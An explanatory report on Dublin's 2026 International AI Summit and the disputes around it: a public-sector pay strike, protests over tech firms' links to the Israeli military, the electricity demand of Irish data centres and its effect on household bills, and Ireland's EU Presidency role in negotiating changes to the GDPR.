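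On the same day, Danny McCoy, chief executive of the employers' group Ibec, criticised a "mania" for using AI to cut costs. The Irish Times' *‘Mania’ for adopting AI to cut costs poses long-term risks* (2026) reported that he asked businesses whether they were "replacing a dependency on your employees with a dependency on AI". He was concerned that profits could end up with the technology giants. A company that dismisses its junior staff may later face higher prices from its AI supplier and have nobody left who can do the work.

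## The protest and the strike picket outside the venue

To reach the summit on 14 October, delegates walked past a picket of striking public servants and what Carolan described as "a cluster of protesters", then went through two layers of security and identity checks. The protesters had come because of the summit and the companies on its stage. The strikers were in a national pay dispute with the government and would almost certainly have been out that day even without the summit, though some of their unions had also been complaining about AI.

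### A strike over pay

More than 300,000 public servants went on strike for 24 hours. The Irish Times' *What services will be affected by the public sector strike* (2026) called it the biggest industrial action of its kind since 2009. Most schools, colleges and universities closed, according to The Irish Times' *Disruption to public services expected as more than 300,000 workers begin strike* (2026). IrishCentral's *Ireland's public sector strike* (2026) estimated that 90,000 teachers and 32,000 nurses took part. Hospitals kept emergency care running but cancelled many clinics and non-urgent procedures, and the courts cancelled almost all sittings.

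The previous pay agreement had expired on 30 June without an agreed successor, according to Fórsa's *Members of largest Irish public service union back industrial action* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site's *Hundreds of thousands in Ireland’s largest public sector strike since 2009* (2026) reports that the old agreement provided general increases of 9.25% over two and a half years, plus 1% through local bargaining. The article is hostile to the government and also criticises the union leaders for calling only one day of action.

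The unions estimated that, despite the increases, the average public servant's pay had fallen at least 5% behind inflation in five years, according to *Members voted for industrial action* (Redmond, 2026) on Fórsa's website. Kevin Callinan, Fórsa's general secretary, wanted the government to commit to protecting living standards before the unions negotiated anything else, but the government wanted to discuss pay together with reform and productivity. Contact between the two sides had almost stopped by early July. On 1 September, Callinan announced that Fórsa members had voted 96.6% in favour of industrial action, on a turnout of 72.6%.

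In its budget on 6 October, the government set aside €1.2 billion for public sector pay. Adrian Kane, deputy general secretary of SIPTU (2026), said this amounted to a rise of about 2.5% in 2027, after pension costs and earlier commitments. The Irish Times had calculated a rise of 3 to 3.5%, the World Socialist Web Site reported. Annual inflation was 4.1%, so on either figure pay would fall further behind prices if inflation stayed at that rate.

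Peter Burke, whose department was running the summit, told Newstalk radio that morning that the strike was "absolutely not" the government's fault (Wilson, 2026, *Burke says public sector must deliver 'better services' as workers strike*). He argued that a strike should be the last resort after real negotiations had failed. He said the government had asked the union leaders to take their seats, and that any deal had to be affordable in the long term. Callinan had already rejected this account in September, saying it was "untrue to say that we're unwilling to negotiate". He objected to talks in which the government had already decided what it would spend.

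The strike was about pay, not AI. In its statement that morning, SIPTU blamed housing, energy and household costs for its members' difficulties and did not mention AI. The closest connection is a remark by Callinan at the September press conference where, according to Redmond, he said that once the unions had a structured approach to pay, they could "move on to the other important issues like AI, remote working and outsourcing".

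That delay mattered for the unions' campaign on AI because Fórsa's executive had wanted clauses on AI in the next public service pay agreement. When Martin promised at the RDS that AI would not displace public servants, those protesting outside had no new agreement that could have made his promise binding.

The strike had little visible effect on the summit, which went ahead. On 9 October, the headline of Hosford's report in the Irish Examiner had quoted an assurance that the event "will not be affected by industrial action". The strikers may not have been picketing the summit, since workers on strike normally picket their own workplaces and the RDS is not a state office. Carolan mentions pickets at public buildings "within earshot of the summit", so the picket line that delegates passed may have been at one of those buildings. SIPTU alone planned up to 2,000 picket lines around the country,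 so there was a fair chance of one near any large venue in Dublin.

The unions could still have chosen the date with the summit in mind, because a government hosting foreign guests has an extra reason to avoid a dispute. On 2 November they threatened another 24-hour strike for 12 November, according to The Irish Times' *Public sector unions threaten second 24-hour national strike on November 12th* (2026). The European Political Community was due to meet in Dublin that day. The overlap with both events is weak evidence that the unions planned it, but the first strike date also fell eight days after the budget, which is reason enough for a strike over pay, and the unions had originally pencilled in 21 October for the second. In November they were still complaining that the government had not made a "credible offer".

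### The protesters and their aims

On 8 October, Lily Casey announced the other gathering in Hot Press, a music and current affairs magazine. In *Protest to take place at International AI Summit in Dublin next week*, Casey (2026) named People Before Profit, Your Tech = Their Deaths and Pals for Palestine Ireland among the groups that planned to take part.

On the day, the protesters carried placards about the environmental, social and military uses and effects of AI. The environmental concerns presumably included the electricity that data centres use. Carolan gave no attendance figure, but her word "cluster" suggests a small crowd. She did not describe any attempt to interrupt the speeches. Two of the three groups that Casey named campaign mainly about Palestine, so the military objection probably had the most organised support.

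People Before Profit is a socialist party with seats in the Oireachtas. In April, Pals for Palestine had worked with several other groups on an anti-war demonstration in Dublin called by the Irish Neutrality League. Hot Press' *Anti-war protest to take place in Dublin next week* (2026) quoted the League's view that the government was undermining Irish neutrality and "facilitating" American and Israeli wars. One of the League's complaints concerned the "triple lock", the rule that Ireland needs approval from the United Nations, its own government and its parliament to send more than a small number of troops abroad. People who shared the League's view could easily have seen the summit as another case of Ireland taking sides, this time by giving American companies a platform. Carolan noted that the venue was only a few hundred metres from the US Embassy.

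Your Tech = Their Deaths made the most detailed case against the technology companies. Jude Farrell, a former Google employee, founded the group around mid-2025. She told the journalist Michael Fox in July that it wanted to inform the public about the companies' role in what she called the genocide in Palestine, and to organise a boycott (*Peter Thiel’s Dialog conference in Ireland shut down by grassroots action*). The group urged people to leave services such as Gmail for alternatives like Proton, a European email provider, and pressed Irish banks and state bodies to stop buying Israeli technology.

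Farrell said she was "not anti-technology" and would support AI for science and medical research. She objected to companies using it to profit from war or to oppress people. She also wanted governments to move to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and adapt, and suggested that if Ireland had to have data centres, they could be "data centers for the people". The technology workers at the Counter Summit had also distinguished between AI and how companies were using it, but they were mainly concerned with employers' treatment of staff in Ireland, while Farrell focused on what the companies' customers did to people abroad.

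Her model was the Dunnes Stores workers, Dublin shop staff who refused in the 1980s to handle South African fruit in protest at apartheid. A boycott of cloud software is harder to organise than a boycott of fruit, because the customer is often an institution and the product is invisible to the people it serves. This may be why the group has focused so much on conferences and contracts, which give protesters a physical place to gather.

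The group had already campaigned against other conferences that year. In February, McGreevy (2026) reported in *Palestine protester charged with trespass after disrupting Google event in Dublin* on protests the group had organised around a Google conference at the 3Arena, a large concert venue. A man ran onto the stage shouting "Shame on Google", and others demonstrated at Dublin Airport as Israeli delegates flew home. In the summer the group joined a campaign against Dialog, an invitation-only conference associated with the investor Peter Thiel and due to take place at a hotel in County Wicklow. News of its cancellation broke on 3 July, before the planned protests began, and the activists claimed credit. Farrell also said that Allied Irish Banks had paused a contract with the software company Snyk after weeks of protests over its founders' service in the Israeli army.

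Those targets were a hotel and a bank, both of which had customers to lose. The summit was a government event, and a boycott group had little chance of getting ministers to call it off.

### The accusations against companies on the stage

The best-documented accusation concerned Google and Amazon, which both had speakers in Dublin. In 2021 the two companies signed Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract. It provides cloud computing, AI and other technology services to the Israeli government "and its military", according to McGreevy.

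The contract shows that the companies are suppliers, but not what the Israeli military does with their services. Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power in a company's data centres, and a customer can use the same machines for payroll records or intercepted phone calls. A supplier can therefore say that it sells a general-purpose product and does not choose the targets. To rebut this, critics would need evidence linking a particular service to a particular operation.

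Much of the protesters' objection, however, does not depend on evidence of specific uses. They believe the army is committing genocide, so they think it is wrong to sell it any computing power, just as it would be wrong to sell it trucks. People who do not accept that the army is committing genocide will want proof of specific uses, so a good part of the argument over Nimbus is about the war.

Activists had made the same accusation against Amazon in July, when they interrupted a talk by its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva. Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, reported that security violently removed one protester. The protester had asked why the organisers were giving a stage to AI executives who "pretend like they have the answers". Critics of the Dublin programme made a similar point about its speakers, though usually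 about jobs or regulation.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has an online monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. The monitor's entry, *Protesters Target Amazon Over AI Support for Israeli Military Operations* (2026), classed the Geneva story as an "AI incident" because the article linked the companies' systems to attacks in Gaza. Software generated the summary from press coverage, and the OECD attaches a notice that such entries do not represent its views. The entry is therefore not much evidence that the accusation is true, though it is good evidence that the press reported it.

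Farrell's claim about Microsoft, whose president gave the morning keynote, involved Ireland directly. She told Fox that the company had kept data from illegal surveillance of Palestinians in data centres "on Irish land", and that this data had then helped others to blackmail, track and kill people. She added that recordings of phone calls were now being used in AI models for recognising voices. She did not name her source in the interview, but the claim is more specific than the one about Nimbus because it concerns a particular kind of data in a particular country, and investigators with access to Microsoft's records could check it. If it is right, Ireland hosted this data as well as the company's European offices, and the Irish authorities would have reason to ask what was on the servers.

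Farrell also said that the Israeli government had placed Google advertisements denying the famine in Gaza, and that the money went through Google's Irish subsidiary. She was less sure of the details. She did not believe the advertisements were booked elsewhere, but said that even if they were, the sales would pass through the Irish accounts for tax reasons. This accusation is about propaganda and does not concern military uses of AI, unless one counts persuasion as part of a war.

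Intel was also at the summit. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union listed Robin Colwell, the company's senior vice president for government affairs, among the speakers on the event's website. Farrell's complaint about Intel was mainly about trade. She said that Ireland was Israel's second-largest trading partner, almost entirely because of Intel, with exports of circuits and chips worth, she thought, just over €3 billion. Even if those figures are right, they describe commerce between the two countries. Chips traded in a manufacturer's ordinary business are not military supplies, although a campaigner for general sanctions would want to stop the trade anyway.

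Farrell wanted general sanctions and was scornful of what the Irish parliament was doing instead. She said that the day before the interview, it had voted to move ahead with the Occupied Territories Bill but leave out services. The bill would restrict trade with Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. By her account, which she admitted was simplified, it would ban about 200,000 worth of oranges. Leaving out services matters for technology because cloud storage and software are services. But even a bill that included services would probably not have covered Nimbus, since that contract is with the Israeli government, not with businesses in the settlements.

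She was harshest about Anthropic, which had a place on a panel. She held the company responsible for the deaths of more than 160 schoolgirls in Minab, Iran, but did not explain what part its technology had played. A claim this grave needs much better evidence than an interview with a campaigner. She also said that Enterprise Ireland had helped Anthropic with grants and publicity when it came to Ireland. IDA Ireland normally handles attracting foreign companies, so she may have named the wrong agency.

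Fox's interview and McGreevy's court report include no response from any of the companies, so they give only the accusers' side. Press accounts of the Dublin speeches do not suggest that the executives addressed the subject on stage. Smith and Hassabis discussed the danger of a system doing something its owner did not intend. The protesters were worried about systems doing exactly what a military customer wants, which neither better testing nor Smith's "safety brakes" would address.

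The official programme had no obvious place for the question either, since defence was not among its listed sectors. The EU's AI Act, the main European law under discussion, exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A campaigner on the regulation panel would therefore have been discussing a law that did not cover the uses that most concerned her. Governments can still restrict sales for these uses through export controls, sanctions and their own purchasing. Farrell did not expect the Irish government to use these powers against American technology companies, so she was asking people to close their accounts.

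## The objection to data centres

Protesters held environmental placards outside the RDS because AI models run in data centres, which need electricity day and night. The government had also linked AI to data centres. One of the summit's three strands covered computing power and energy, and in June Peter Burke had called data centres "central to delivering" Ireland's ambition to lead in AI, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke publishes report on the economic value of data centres* (2026). Anyone who already blamed data centres for high bills had a reason to object to a summit that promoted AI.

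Friends of the Earth Ireland, the group leading the Irish campaign, had made a similar argument when Martin went to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It complained that technology lobbyists were trying to loosen the EU's AI Act so that companies could build more data centres (Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Friends of the Earth calls on Irish politicians*). This oversimplified the companies' motives, since they have other reasons to want lighter rules, such as the cost of compliance.

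### The share of Irish electricity

Data centres used 23.2% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to figures the Central Statistics Office published in July. Campaigners say "almost a quarter", which is fair. FactCheckNI reached the same conclusion in *Energy on this island*, a fact check of similar claims in the press.

| Year | Data centres (gigawatt hours) | All other users (gigawatt hours) | Data centres' share |
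|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 24,930 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Consumption by all other users rose by only 8% in the decade, so data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in the country's electricity demand. Campaigners often point out that data centres now use more electricity than urban households (18%), but they use less than all households combined (28%).

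The CSO does not separate AI from data centres' other work, such as storing files and running websites. Nearly two-thirds of the increase since 2015 had happened by the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the recent boom in AI cannot explain most of it. As an argument against AI, the objection is mainly about future growth. EirGrid, the national grid operator, forecasts that data centres will use 31% of electricity by 2034, according to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the Irish energy regulator. That forecast may be too high, because it starts from 9.4 terawatt hours in 2025 and the CSO's metered figure for that year was 7.7, though the two figures may not cover quite the same thing.

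### How a large user can raise other people's bills

A grid needs enough power stations and cables for its busiest hour, which in Ireland is usually on a winter evening. If large new users add to that peak faster than companies can build power stations, somebody has to find extra supply quickly. An internal government memo from November 2024, reported by RTÉ, linked the expansion of data centres to the state's purchase of generating capacity on "an emergency, non-market basis". Taxpayers and electricity customers bore the cost. The memo also mentioned "upward pressure on electricity prices".

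Customers pay for the cables and substations through network charges, which the regulator divides among them. According to an opinion column in The Irish Times (2026), households paid an extra €50 million a year from 2010 to 2022, or €600 million in all, under a policy to reduce the bills of large energy users. The column put this at €600 per household, but there were somewhat under two million households, so the average was probably a little over €300. Factories benefited as well as data centres. Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the opposition party Sinn Féin, argued in *Government must fully publish data centre report* that the imbalance had continued. She said households pay ten times as much as data centres for grid upgrades (presumably per unit of electricity).

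In the wholesale electricity market, the operator calls on the cheapest sources first, usually wind and solar, and then on more expensive ones until supply meets demand, a sequence known as the merit order. The last and most expensive station needed sets the price that all of them receive, and in Ireland that station often burns gas.

Suppose that on a windy night homes and ordinary businesses need 4,000 megawatts, and wind farms can supply 4,500. Wind meets all of that demand, and the price is low. Irish data centres drew about 875 megawatts on average in 2025, so adding them raises demand to 4,875 megawatts, and the operator has to start a gas plant for the last 375. Gas now sets the price of all 4,875 megawatts, including the 4,000 the other customers would have used anyway. Suppliers eventually pass the higher cost on to households.

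A large customer can also lower bills. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a paper about the United States, point out that retail prices reflect average costs and not just the cost of the next unit. A new data centre that pays its full share of an existing grid spreads the fixed costs over more electricity. This works best where the grid has spare capacity, and Ireland's emergency purchases suggest that its grid had little.

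### The €715 million estimate

In *The Cost of Data Centres*, published in May 2026, Seán Fearon, an ecological economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, estimated that data centres had added €715 million to Irish household electricity bills between 2015 and 2023 through the merit-order effect. Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, a campaign group based in Germany, commissioned the study.

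He used hourly data for those nine years, according to CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026), a summary by a British research centre where he is a fellow. The demand figures came from EirGrid and wholesale prices from a database run by Europe's grid operators. He modelled how prices rise with residual demand, which is the demand left for other power stations once renewables have produced what they can, and compared the real grid with a hypothetical one without data centres. He describes data centres, which draw power at a nearly constant rate, as "a rising floor" under everyone else's consumption that causes gas to set the price more often.

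The total comes to about €360 for the average household, or €40 a year. But in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas, data centres added 8.5% to household bills, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland*. The poorest households paid an extra €209 from 2021 to 2023, or about €70 a year. According to the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*, Fearon projected a further €295 to €644 per household for 2025 to 2034, or about €30 to €64 a year, depending on how fast the sector grows.

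Fearon wrote that the work was "a modelling exercise" and that all the results were estimates. The imaginary grid is the hardest part to check. Some technology companies sign long contracts that help developers finance wind farms, so Ireland might have had less wind power without data centres, which would make the true effect smaller. However, the €715 million covers only wholesale costs, and network charges and the emergency power stations would add to it.

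Some of the publicity went further than the study. Beyond Fossil Fuels said in *As Europe bets on AI and data centres, Ireland shows the risk* (2026) that data centres had "drained" €715 million from the Irish economy. But Fearon estimated what households paid, and some of that money went to Irish power companies.

### The EU's target and Ireland's connection rules

Beyond Fossil Fuels presented the study as a warning to the rest of the EU, where the Commission wants to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Irish data centres already tripled their electricity consumption between 2019 and 2025, and their share of the country's electricity rose from 9% to 23%. Most member states start from a much lower share and have larger grids, so the same growth would be easier to absorb. If Irish data centres tripled their consumption again while other consumption stayed flat, they would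 use nearly half of the country's electricity. But the target is for the EU as a whole and does not oblige Ireland to triple its own capacity.

The CRU had restricted new connections for years. From November 2021, grid operators could offer a data centre a connection only if it was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The regulator did not consider a moratorium (a halt on new data centres) appropriate, but the rules were so strict that they amounted to one in practice, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. Annual growth in data centres' electricity consumption fell from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2024 and 2025. Consumption kept growing, probably because companies were still filling centres that already had contracts.

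On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced those restrictions with a policy for all new applications. Its main requirements are:

- **Generation:** The developer must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most power the centre can draw from the grid. This plant must also sell into the wholesale market.
- **Renewables:** At least 80% of the centre's annual demand must come from additional renewable projects in the Republic that have not relied on state support schemes. The developer has six years to get them running.
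- **Location:** The grid operators must consider whether the network at that particular site has room.

The first two requirements apply to data centres with a capacity above 10 megavolt-amperes (about 10 megawatts), according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

Burke described the rules in June as stricter than they are. He said new data centres would have to generate their own energy on site or nearby, with 80% of it from renewable sources. Under the CRU's policy, the plant beside the data centre can burn gas and the wind farm can be anywhere in the Republic. The 80% is counted over a whole year, so a centre can meet it with surplus wind power in January and still depend on gas on a calm evening in July.

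The policy will therefore probably do more to prevent shortages than to lower prices. Developers will bring their own power stations, which makes further emergency purchases less likely, and the extra wind farms will lower prices when the wind blows. But Fearon found that in most of his scenarios more renewables would not offset the growth in demand. The policy also comes late, since the CRU says EirGrid's forecast of 31% by 2034 is for demand already under contract. A moratorium on new connections would also come late, which may be why the campaigners also want firm limits on the expansion of existing data centres.

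### Jobs, tax and investment

The government's main evidence for data centres is KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), which Burke's department commissioned and published on 2 June. KPMG estimated that building and running data centres supported 19,500 jobs in 2024, along with €280 million in employment-related tax. The department gave more prominence to a figure of 875,000 jobs that data centres "anchored" in other parts of the economy.

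To get that figure, KPMG asked data-centre customers in six sectors what proportion of their Irish operations needed a data centre within 10 to 50 kilometres. It applied the answers to each sector's output and converted the result into jobs. The total includes about 201,000 jobs in health and social work. KPMG states that these are not jobs in the data-centre industry and that it sought "magnitude rather than precise attribution". A hospital that depends on a nearby data centre would still need nurses if companies built no more data centres.

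In *Over 870,000 jobs created by data centres?*, the columnist Una Mullally (2026) compared crediting data centres with those jobs to crediting traffic lights with every job that people drive to. Friends of the Earth Ireland counts only 3,300 direct jobs. KPMG counts about 8,500 in operations, probably because it includes suppliers.

An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) complained that the construction jobs in KPMG's total were temporary and would fall to zero by 2030. That projection assumes that no developer signs a new grid contract, so the industry could equally cite the fall to zero as an effect of a moratorium. The editorial's other complaint, that KPMG had left out the effect on household bills, is harder to answer. Boylan said the original terms of reference had explicitly included examining increases in electricity prices from grid upgrades.

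Documents that Sinn Féin obtained under freedom of information law then showed that officials had asked for changes to KPMG's draft. According to Friends of the Earth Ireland, the deleted material included the cost of giving data centres priority over housing and a recommendation for mandatory water and energy targets. The group called this "deliberate suppression". The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026) reports Burke's reply that there was "nothing underhanded" and that officials had only held KPMG to its terms of reference. This could explain why the housing comparison was removed, but not why electricity prices, which the terms covered, got so little attention.

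The industry has a better argument about investment. KPMG found that companies with a European headquarters in Ireland value having their data centres there too, and warned that limits could lead to the loss of up to 94,000 jobs and €1.6 billion a year in employment-related tax by 2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*. In a second study, the economist Jim Power and Gerard O'Neill of Amárach Research also warned of a "considerable risk" to foreign investment. They said data centres played a critical role in the country's corporate tax receipts and that some people had "demonised" them, the Irish Examiner's *Irish data centres 'demonised' despite their 'critical role' in ICT sector* reported.

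The restrictions of 2021 to 2025 partly tested these warnings. New connections nearly stopped, yet in 2026 the government could still claim to host most of the world's largest technology companies. This is only weak evidence that a formal moratorium would be harmless, because data centres with existing contracts almost doubled their consumption in those four years, and a company that had used all its contracted capacity might behave differently.

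### The march of 7 November and the industry's reply

About 2,000 people marched through Dublin on Saturday 7 November to demand a moratorium on new data centres. That figure is the organisers' estimate, from a Friends of the Earth statement printed in the Westmeath Examiner's *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026) called the march the first national protest against data centres and said demonstrators repeatedly raised energy bills and a lack of transparency. Rosi Leonard, who leads Friends of the Earth's data-centre campaign, told the government to "put people before big tech" and called for an independent assessment of the risks to energy and water supplies.

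The march was part of a Europe-wide day of action. In *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026), Friends of the Earth Ireland promised 80 events in 16 countries. By the eve of the march, The Irish Times put the number at almost 100 in *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026).

The organisers do not appear to have linked the march to the summit. In its invitation, Friends of the Earth gave electricity use, the small number of jobs, noise and the dispute over the KPMG report as reasons to come. The date came from the European campaign (Stop Dirty Data Centres, 2026). Hot Press made the connection itself by tagging its announcement of the march, *Major protest to take place in Dublin* (Casey, 2026), with "international-ai-summit".

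The European campaign linked the march to AI. It objected to "the explosion of AI data centres", and its list of harms included energy bills, job losses, surveillance and warfare. People at the Counter Summit and outside the RDS had raised most of the same objections in October.

Less than two weeks later, the industry held its annual conference, DataCentres Ireland, at the RDS. Many of the panels returned to why the public disliked data centres, according to Kapila's (2026) *At DataCentres Ireland conference, speakers muse on what they see*. Mike Meyer, chief executive of the advisory firm Portman Partners, blamed many of the objections on "misinformation". He said he had tried to counter it on Instagram but had given up because the backlash was "astronomical".

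Meyer could have found examples, such as the €600 per household or the money "drained" from the economy. But the campaign's most important number is an official statistic, and the government's memo supports the campaign's claim about prices.

Una Mullally replied to the industry in her Irish Times column on 23 November. She acknowledged the frustration on display at a recent conference in Dublin, almost certainly this one, but thought the public had a point. The column's headline, *Irish concerns about data centres are real* (Mullally, 2026), also rejects the idea that these concerns are "just a US import". Earlier events in Ireland support her view. Friends of the Earth had demonstrated at the same conference in November 2024, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Climate Campaigners call on next Government to ban new Data Centres*, and the Irish regulator had tightened its rules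 on connections three years before that.

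## Hosting the companies while negotiating their rules

Irish authorities decide which data centres may connect to the national grid, but EU law governs the personal data inside them. In October 2026 Ireland was chairing talks on changing that law. A week before the summit, The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) described a reception that Google had recently held in Brussels to mark Ireland's Presidency. Irish policymakers and diplomats drank inside while protesters across the street held placards reading "Break up Google" and "Shame on Ireland".

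Critics had the same objection to the summit, that Ireland was giving the companies a platform and access to ministers and commissioners in the weeks when it was supposed to be a neutral chair. Carolan wrote that the talks were then in their "final stages", but this was true only of the talks among governments. The European Parliament was still months from agreeing its own position.

### What a Presidency can do

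The country holding the Presidency chairs most Council meetings, sets the agenda and represents the Council, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody (2026). When governments negotiate a law, it also drafts the compromise texts. Once the governments have a common position, the Presidency negotiates with Parliament on their behalf in trilogues, three-way talks that include the Commission.

Drafting is probably the most useful of these powers, because whoever writes the text chooses which ideas officials from the other countries discuss. But the text still needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ireland has just over 1% of that population, so it cannot push through a clause that the large countries dislike. A February analysis in The Irish Times (2026) called the Presidency "one cog in the complex EU policymaking machine".

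### The changes in dispute

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 in two parts, one of which amended the AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal on that part in May 2026, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported, and it has been in force since 27 July. Among other things, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The companies at the summit had a strong interest in the amendment, but negotiators had settled its terms before Ireland took over the Council presidency.

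The other part was still under negotiation in October. It would mainly amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's central law on personal data, and the rules on cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. It would also consolidate several laws on data and change how companies report cybersecurity incidents, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

One dispute was over what counts as personal data. Companies often pseudonymise records by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. The Commission's proposal could have put some of these records outside the GDPR, such as those a company received without the key. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The governments had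 opposed the change since February and kept the existing definition. But an Irish draft of 2 October still let certain recipients treat pseudonymised data as non-personal, subject to extra safeguards, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org.

The dispute over AI training was fiercer. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets a company use data without asking people, provided its interest outweighs their rights. A new clause, Article 88bis in the Council's text, would confirm that companies can use this ground for AI. On 21 September the Austrian privacy group noyb published a leaked Irish draft of the clause. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, called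 the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb, companies could use old chats and social media posts, including those of people who had never been customers of an AI company. The Irish Times reported Schrems's warning of a data "land grab" the same day in *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

Other accounts make the clause sound less sweeping. Stroebele Romero reported that it requires companies to meet certain standards, and the latest draft included a right to object. In a second statement on 23 October, noyb answered that the clause adds nothing to the safeguards already in the GDPR. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights in each case. If noyb reads the clause correctly, the company could skip that step, and individuals would have to find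 out about the training and object. Objecting would also do little for someone whose data a company had already used, since particular data is hard to remove from a trained model.

On cookies, the Commission had proposed letting people refuse tracking once, for example in their browser, and requiring websites to respect that choice for at least six months. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), also for netzpolitik.org, this was the only part of the package that civil society welcomed. Germany and France opposed it, warning of damage to European business. The governments in the Council dropped it and lengthened the list of purposes, such as measuring audiences, for which a website needs no consent.

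### The call for Ireland to step aside

On 9 July, three months before the summit, more than 50 academics published an open letter in the Financial Times raising the conflict of interest and asking Ireland to withdraw from any role in talks on digital rules and corporate tax during its Presidency. They suggested that Lithuania, which holds the Presidency next, should lead those talks. The signatories included Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard and Abeba Birhane, who was later on the programme of the Workers' AI Counter Summit. Birhane's laboratory, AIAL, hosts the letter on its website as *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters* (2026).

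Most of the signatories' evidence was about enforcement. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their supervision for the whole EU. *Kemény hangú levelet írtak tudósok az ír EU-elnökségnek* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, printed the full letter. The signatories wrote that Ireland had not completed any EU-level investigation of Google in ten years of the GDPR, and that a serving data protection commissioner had been a leading lobbyist for Meta. The foreign minister, Helen McEntee, had posed for a photograph with a Meta lobbyist after a meeting about the Presidency's priorities.

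If these claims are right, they are good evidence that the companies and the Irish state are close. They are weaker evidence about the Presidency, because the Data Protection Commission is independent of the government and does not run Council meetings. The meeting with McEntee is more relevant because it was about the Presidency, although companies lobby the ministers of every country that holds it.

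Peter Burke rejected the charge the next day, saying Ireland had "a very strong track record of being an independent, honest broker", and the government did not step aside. Dempsey and Marchese (2026) reported in Tech Policy Press that there were close to a hundred signatories by August, and argued that Ireland should welcome academics' scrutiny.

Defenders of Ireland pointed out that other countries have chaired talks in which they had a stake. Tech Policy Press' *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda Is Really Set* gives France's Presidency in 2022 as an example. The precedent explains why nobody in Brussels expected Ireland to withdraw, but it does not make the conflict of interest harmless. It could also be used to argue for stricter rules for every Presidency. Barry Colfer of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, told The Brussels Times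 that Irish officials took the role of honest broker "really seriously". He thought their position on digital rules reflected ordinary divisions within the EU.

The Good Lobby's *Can transparency compensate for a conflict of interest* (2026) credited the government with holding a public consultation on its priorities, which drew nearly 500 submissions. The group, which campaigns for fairer lobbying, still saw a "glaring conflict of interest". Financial Justice Ireland, an Irish campaign group, wrote that the country had an "uninspiring record" on tax and technology regulation. The Counter Summit's organisers told Carolan that the government's industrial policy had been to "pander to the needs of the tech giants". Carolan also cited Amnesty International among the critics who regard the Omnibus as deregulation.

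### The case for simplification

The Commission argues that companies face too many overlapping digital laws, and that it can streamline them to improve competitiveness while keeping existing protections. It expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). That is about €11 per person in the EU, so the main economic hope must be that companies will develop products they would otherwise have avoided.

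The Irish government accepted this reasoning well before the summit. A draft government paper from the start of the year, which The Irish Times reported in February, described the exercise as "better regulation, not deregulation". In October Thomas Byrne, the minister for European affairs, said the changes would cut the cost of compliance and "boost competitiveness and innovation". A spokesperson for the Presidency told The Brussels Times that it was "fully upholding" privacy and fundamental rights, but declined to say whether Ireland was acting as an honest broker.

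The argument works best for paperwork. A small firm that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several authorities under different laws, and sparing it some of those reports need not weaken anyone's privacy. The argument is harder to apply to AI training, because the companies with the most personal data gain the most from permission to use it. In noyb's view, most European firms lack both the data and the capital to compete with the American giants. Aura Salla, a centre-right Finnish member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators on the package, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. But she also worries about who benefits, and would prefer European data to stay with European companies. She suggested that American companies should at least pay for it.

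Critics on both sides complained about the lack of analysis behind the proposals. The privacy group noyb said the Commission chose a fast-track procedure and did not assess the effect on fundamental rights. The German government, which mostly wanted looser rules, would have liked an impact assessment too.

### Corporation tax

Critics thought Ireland would favour the companies because of the tax they paid. Microsoft and Apple paid about 40% of the country's corporation tax in 2025, Carolan reported. The Brussels Times gave almost the same share for 2024 and put it at roughly €11 billion, or about €2,000 for each person living in Ireland. Both shares come from the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog, which did not name the two companies.

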